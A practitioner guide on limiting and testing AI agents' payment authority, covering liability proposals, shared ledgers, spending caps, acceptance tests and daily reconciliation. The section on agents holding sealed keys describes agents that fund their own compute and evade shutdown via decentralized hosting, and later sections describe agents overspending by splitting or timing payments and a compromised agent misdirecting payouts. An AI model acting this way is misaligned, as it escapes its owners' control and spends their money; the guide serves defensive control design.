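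In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorized the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so neither a fraud claim nor a complaint about delivery applies.

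Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also founded the company Integria AI, makes three proposals:

- **Mandates that record intent.** They would include priorities, acceptable trade-offs and rules such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".
- **A liability framework.** It would decide in advance who pays, for example the party that could have prevented the mistake most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chips, by making the party that hadn't upgraded pay for certain counterfeit fraud.
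- **A duty of loyalty.** Platforms would have to disclose payments from merchants and serve the user's interests, much as financial advisers must.

The opposing view is that existing rules are enough. US rules mostly decide who bears such a loss among the payer, the bank and the merchants, although Wagman writes that no rule does. The payer authorized the agent, so the payer bears the loss. A payer who thinks the agent was defective can bring a claim against its provider under contract or consumer law. Companies also can't easily disclaim responsibility for their software. Cross mentions a case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot had acted independently. On this view, special rules for agents would mainly encourage people to give careless instructions.

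This view works well for the example firm, which chose its model, wrote the instructions and can require free cancellation. It is weaker for a family using a platform's agent, because the family can't see why the agent misread the date, and a claim over a few hundred dollars is rarely worth a lawyer's fee. The platform can test its agent on thousands of bookings and correct a recurring error once for everyone. Under Wagman's own test, the loss should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, so the platform should pay for clear misreadings and the user for ambiguous requests. An enforcement attorney from New York went further at the conference that PYMNTS covered and argued that AI providers should bear the loss whenever their software exceeds its instructions.

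Insurance could cover some of these losses without a new law. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard in which an agent's fee stays in escrow until the agent succeeds. For jobs where the agent handles the customer's money, the standard adds collateral and, optionally, an underwriter who pays if the agent fails. The underwriter would need a way to decide whether the agent had failed, and would probably ask for the written priorities that Wagman wants in a mandate.

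Cross reports that a US bill introduced in October 2026 by Senators Hawley and Murphy would extend computer-crime liability to developers and operators whose agents cause hacking damage, but the bill would not help a family whose agent booked the wrong flights.

The firm can already apply one of Wagman's ideas by having its program refuse any nonrefundable booking that the manager hasn't separately approved.

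### An agent that holds its own keys

Every method of stopping a wallet described so far works only if the firm or a provider can control the key. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that run in protected hardware, which generates a key that nobody can extract, including the person who deployed the agent. Such an agent can earn money by trading or selling analysis and use it to buy more computing power. If it runs out of money, it stops, but anyone can restart it by sending more.

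Other parties can still refuse to deal with the agent:

| Party | What it can refuse | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Circle can block an address from moving USDC | payments in ether or other tokens that nobody can freeze |
| Exchange or custodial wallet | transactions from accounts whose keys it holds | transfers directly on the blockchain |
| Hosting firm | running the agent on its servers | running it elsewhere, if a copy and the key survive |
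| Model provider | answering the agent's requests | using another model |
| Seller or facilitator | accepting or processing the agent's payments | paying someone else |

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that blockchain accounts generally can't be frozen, although the provider of a custodial wallet can have some control over it. USDC is an exception because its issuer, Circle, can block an address. But the firm can't order Circle to do this, and the agent may have moved the money before Circle acts. A block also doesn't return money to the firm.

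Hosting is often the more practical place to intervene. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that owning a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, since operators can still shut down the servers or the model it relies on. A shutdown is less certain to work if the agent buys computing power from a decentralized network with many suppliers. If the only copy of the key is sealed inside the hardware, shutting it down may also make the money inaccessible to everyone, including the firm.

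The firm has no reason to accept this risk for a $20 data budget. If it wants an agent with a sealed key, it should keep the money in a smart account that it owns and give the agent's key an allowance of $20 a month. The firm can then revoke the allowance without access to the hardware, and the agent keeps only what it has already drawn. At least two people should be able to use the owner's key, so the firm can still stop the agent if one of them leaves or dies.

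## Testing the controls before the agent spends

The firm can set every limit correctly and still lose more than it budgeted, because most limits cover one payment or one payment method. Before the agent starts, the firm should calculate the total its limits allow and then try to get around its own controls.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the $100 check, but they come to $270, and nothing stops the third unless some program keeps the day's total. A more accurate check on each purchase wouldn't help, because no purchase breaks a rule on its own.

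Some designs for agent payments don't reliably enforce a limit on total spending. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing permissions between agents, a 50-cent budget limits a single permission token, and the software that runs the agents has to track the total. *AESP* (2026) tracks totals but allows a payment if any of the agent's policies permits it, so a loose policy overrides a strict one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, finds that checks on single transactions don't stop an agent from exceeding the intended spending by repeating, splitting or timing its payments.

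### The combined exposure

Suppose some hotels accept payment tokens and others only cards, so the firm gives its agent both. The token draws on the manager's own credit card. The month's budget is $510: $120 for the subscription, $370 for the hotel and $20 for data. If nobody looks at the accounts for 30 days that include the end of a month, the exposure is:

| Method | What its limits allow | Exposure |
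|---|---|---|
| Subscription card | two monthly caps of $120 | $240 |
| Hotel card | one payment | $370 |
| Hotel token | one payment | $370 |
| Data wallet | the balance | $20 |
| **Total** | | **$1,000** |

The agent could spend almost twice the budget, not counting any late charges, by renewing the subscription on 31 January and again on 1 February, and by booking one room with a card and another with a token.

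The simplest remedy is to have the methods draw on the same money. Stripe lets a firm create a Shared Payment Token from one of its own virtual cards. If the firm makes the hotel token from the single-use hotel card, booking with either the token or the card should use up the card's one payment. The firm can then fund the two cards with a total of $490, with no credit line or automatic top-up, and put $20 in the wallet, which lowers its exposure to $510.

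A $490 monthly limit on the cardholder would be weaker because it resets on the first of the month. The second renewal charge would still go through, and total charges could reach $610. A prepaid balance doesn't reset, but it also doesn't reserve money for a particular job. A second renewal charge would leave too little for the hotel, so each card still needs its own limit.

### One ledger for every method

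A shared ledger can cover cards and stablecoins together and set money aside for each job. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes one for single-use cards, pre-authorizations and mandates. Applied to the hotel, it would work like this:

1. The firm's program records an identifier, the payee and the $370 limit, and only then asks the provider for a card.
2. If that request times out, the program retries with the same identifier, so the provider doesn't create a second card.
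3. If the agent then asks for a token, the program adds $370 to the $510 already reserved, gets $880, and refuses.
4. To switch to a token, the program cancels the card, confirms that no approved charge is waiting for capture, and releases the $370.

The ledger counts the card's whole limit from the start, so the total holds even if the program learns of a charge late. It cannot count a payment method that the program never recorded, such as a spare card or a forgotten login. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that such a record can account for every payment, but only if every route to a payment passes through it.

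This ledger, like the x402 client's, needs a lock to handle simultaneous requests. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets for model usage, a different expense that involves the same arithmetic. When Khan tested agents sharing a budget, they overspent in all 30 runs with an unlocked counter and in none with a properly locked one. *APEX* (2026) computes the day's spending from settled or used payments, and such a total can miss payments still in progress.

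Coinbase's x402 client reserves money for a payment and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unclear. A firm using the client may then spend less than its budget, but that is safer than overspending.

A wallet that works on several blockchains needs the same care. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) advises keeping one total across all networks or dividing the budget among them, and never giving each network the whole amount. It is unclear whether Circle's global limit is one total for all its blockchains or the same total on each. The firm can avoid the question by holding money only on Base.

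Payments can stay within a spending cap and still go to the wrong recipients. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has four payouts to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an alternative recipient for each but allows at most one change, and later decides to change the recipient of the 12. A compromised agent instead pays the old recipient of the 12 and the alternative recipients of the other three, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. A cap of 12 units on payments to alternative recipients permits this, because 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. A limit of one such payment reduces the worst possible loss to 16 units (12 + 4).

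In tests on larger sets of payments, the count limit reduced the worst loss by 2.7% to 16.9%. It has no advantage when all the amounts are equal, but it takes almost no effort to add. For the hotel, a limit of one booking stops the agent from booking two $180 rooms at different hotels, which a $370 total limit would allow.

### The acceptance test

The firm should send the test requests itself, using the agent's credentials. Asking the agent to overspend mostly tests the model, and if the model declines, the request never reaches the control. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* states that, in the company's own product, the agent's code has no spending cap and the rules at the signing service enforce every limit.

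Each attempt should break only one rule. A $500 charge from the wrong hotel proves little about the merchant check, because the amount limit would stop it anyway. A low balance can also hide a fault by stopping a transfer that the controls would have allowed. You et al. therefore ran their attacks twice, once with a practically unlimited balance, so that only the signature's terms could stop a transfer, and once with a realistic balance. In the realistic run, losses from 90 unlimited allowances totaled $180,000, or $2,000 each.

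| Attempt | Expected refusal | Party that should refuse | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel that the manager didn't pick charges the hotel card $100 | declined at authorization | the firm's authorization program | merchant ID, amount and recorded reason |
| Ten $120 charges reach the subscription card at once | nine of the ten declined | the firm's program, using a locked total | time and result of each charge, and the closing balance |
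| The hotel captures $412 after a $370 authorization | none; the manager gets an alert | nobody can refuse it on a card | both amounts and the time of the alert |
| The agent books two nights separately at $180, eleven minutes apart, with approval required above $200 | the second night waits for approval | the firm's approval program | the approval request, showing $360 for the trip |
| The data seller's server asks for $0.02 | no signature | the x402 client, and the signing service if the tester bypasses the client | the server's offer and both refusals |
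| The agent requests a one-cent permit that names the data seller as spender | no signature | the signing service | the request, the refusal and a zero allowance on the blockchain |
| A merchant charges the card after the firm freezes it | declined at authorization | the card issuer | times of the freeze and the charge |
| The agent requests a payment after the firm suspends its wallet access | no signature | the signing service | times of the suspension and the request |
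| The agent requests a token for a room that already has a card | no token | the firm's ledger program | both requests and the ledger entry |
| The agent's login tries to raise a limit | no change | the card issuer or wallet provider | the error and the unchanged limit |

The firm should pair each attempt with a similar payment that ought to succeed, such as $100 at an approved hotel. Otherwise a card that declines everything would pass most of the test.

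Payments already under way need a separate test. The tester obtains a signature, suspends the agent's access and then submits the signed payment. The payment should succeed if submitted within its one-minute validity period and fail if submitted later. The log should list it as outstanding until it settles or expires.

Faults that depend on timing may not appear on the first try. Ling and colleagues found repeated deliveries in three of 50 rounds. At that rate, a single test would miss the fault 94% of the time, but 50 tests would all miss it only about 5% of the time. The firm should therefore run the simultaneous charges at least 50 times, which a program can do for free in a test environment.

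### Which tests need real money

A firm can run all the card charges in the table in a test environment. According to Stripe's *Testing Issuing*, a tester can simulate an authorization with chosen merchant details, then capture more than the authorized amount or capture it several times. Stripe's *Create a test-mode force capture* describes how to add charges of any amount without a normal authorization. Before testing on Stripe, the firm has to enter a test address for its authorization program, or the tests won't include the merchant check. At Checkout.com, the simulator in *Card testing* can also increase an approved authorization, as a hotel might for room service.

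Stripe's test cards don't work at outside merchants, so the tester supplies the merchant's details for each simulated purchase. A real hotel may appear under a different name, country or category, so the firm also needs a small live trial. It can try the hotel card on a cheap, refundable purchase from an unapproved hotel, which should fail, and then make a refundable booking at an approved one. That booking uses up the single-use card, so the agent will need a new one. The first $120 renewal can test the subscription card live. The firm can't make a real hotel overcharge it, so it can test an excessive capture only in the test environment.

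For x402, the firm can run a small server that quotes the wrong price on Base Sepolia, Base's test network. Coinbase points to a free facilitator there that needs no account. The client's check accepts only network 8453, and Base Sepolia is 84532, so the client would refuse every offer before checking the price. The tester has to change the network number and the USDC address for the test, then change them back afterwards.

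Base advises developers to keep the cap on total spending in durable storage that all running copies of the program share. To test this, the firm can spend part of the test budget, restart the program and start a second copy. Both copies should continue from the same total.

The permit test works best on a local copy of the blockchain, where the tester can move the clock forward. If the signing rule allows the permit, the tester can submit it, move the clock forward 30 days and check whether the spender can still draw the money.

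Circle's spending policies don't work on test networks, so the firm has to test them with real USDC. It can put $0.10 in the wallet and send payments to two other addresses it owns, only one of which is on the approved list. A payment of $0.02 to the listed address should fail because the amount is too high, and a payment of $0.01 to the other should fail because the payee isn't approved. If the monthly cap is temporarily set to $0.03, a fourth one-cent payment to the listed address should also fail. Because the firm owns both addresses, it keeps the money if a control doesn't work. If Circle accepts only whole-dollar caps, the same test needs a few dollars.

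x402's *Quickstart for Sellers* recommends this order too, with a test network first and then small real payments.

### What to log and check each day

The log entry should exist before the payment does. *Hardening x402* (2026) puts its log among the checks that run before the client signs, which also makes it possible to record refused offers. For every attempt, the firm should keep:

- the job, the order number and the ledger identifier
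- the payee, the amount and the limit in force
- the approval, with the name of the person and the screen they saw
- for a card, the authorization, the reason for the decision and each capture
- for a stablecoin payment, the server's offer, the type of signature, the spender if there is one, the single-use number, the expiry and the blockchain transaction
- every change to a limit, and every freeze or revocation

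A seller's reply doesn't prove that a payment went through. Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* traces an x402 exchange in which the server reports success and gives a transaction number, but the example only simulates settlement, so no money moves.

Once a day, a program should compare the ledger with the card issuer's records and the blockchain, in both directions. Checking only the payments listed in the ledger would miss any that bypassed it. Nandi and colleagues show that two histories can produce identical reports even though one contains an extra, unrecorded payment. The wallet balance provides an independent check. If the data wallet opens at $20.00 and the ledger lists 67 one-cent payments, it should close at $19.33. If it closes at $18.33, the ledger is missing $1.00 in payments.

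Some entries will stay open for more than a day because card purchases usually settle one or two days after authorization, according to Stripe, and hotel charges can take much longer. The program should carry open entries forward and recalculate the total when the final amount arrives. Only one process at a time should fetch and record a payment's status. In Nandi and colleagues' tests, parallel workers recorded the provider's responses out of order and created a conflict in the accounts.

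These signs call for action the same day:

| Sign | What may have failed | First action |
|---|---|---|
| A settled amount exceeds the authorized one, or has no authorization | nothing on the card could refuse the charge | ask the merchant for the reason, and dispute the charge if there isn't one |
| A new payee appears | the merchant check or address list, or someone has copied the credentials | freeze the card or suspend the wallet |
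| One order has several payments or signatures | the client signs again after errors | stop the client and look up each payment |
| An allowance remains on the wallet | the signing service accepted an approval or permit | revoke it, and move the balance if a permit may still be unused |

A permit doesn't appear on the blockchain until someone submits it, so the daily check has to search the signing log as well as the current allowances. After any of these signs, the firm should repeat the acceptance test for the control that failed before restarting the agent. It should repeat the whole test whenever it changes a provider, a limit or the program that runs the agent.
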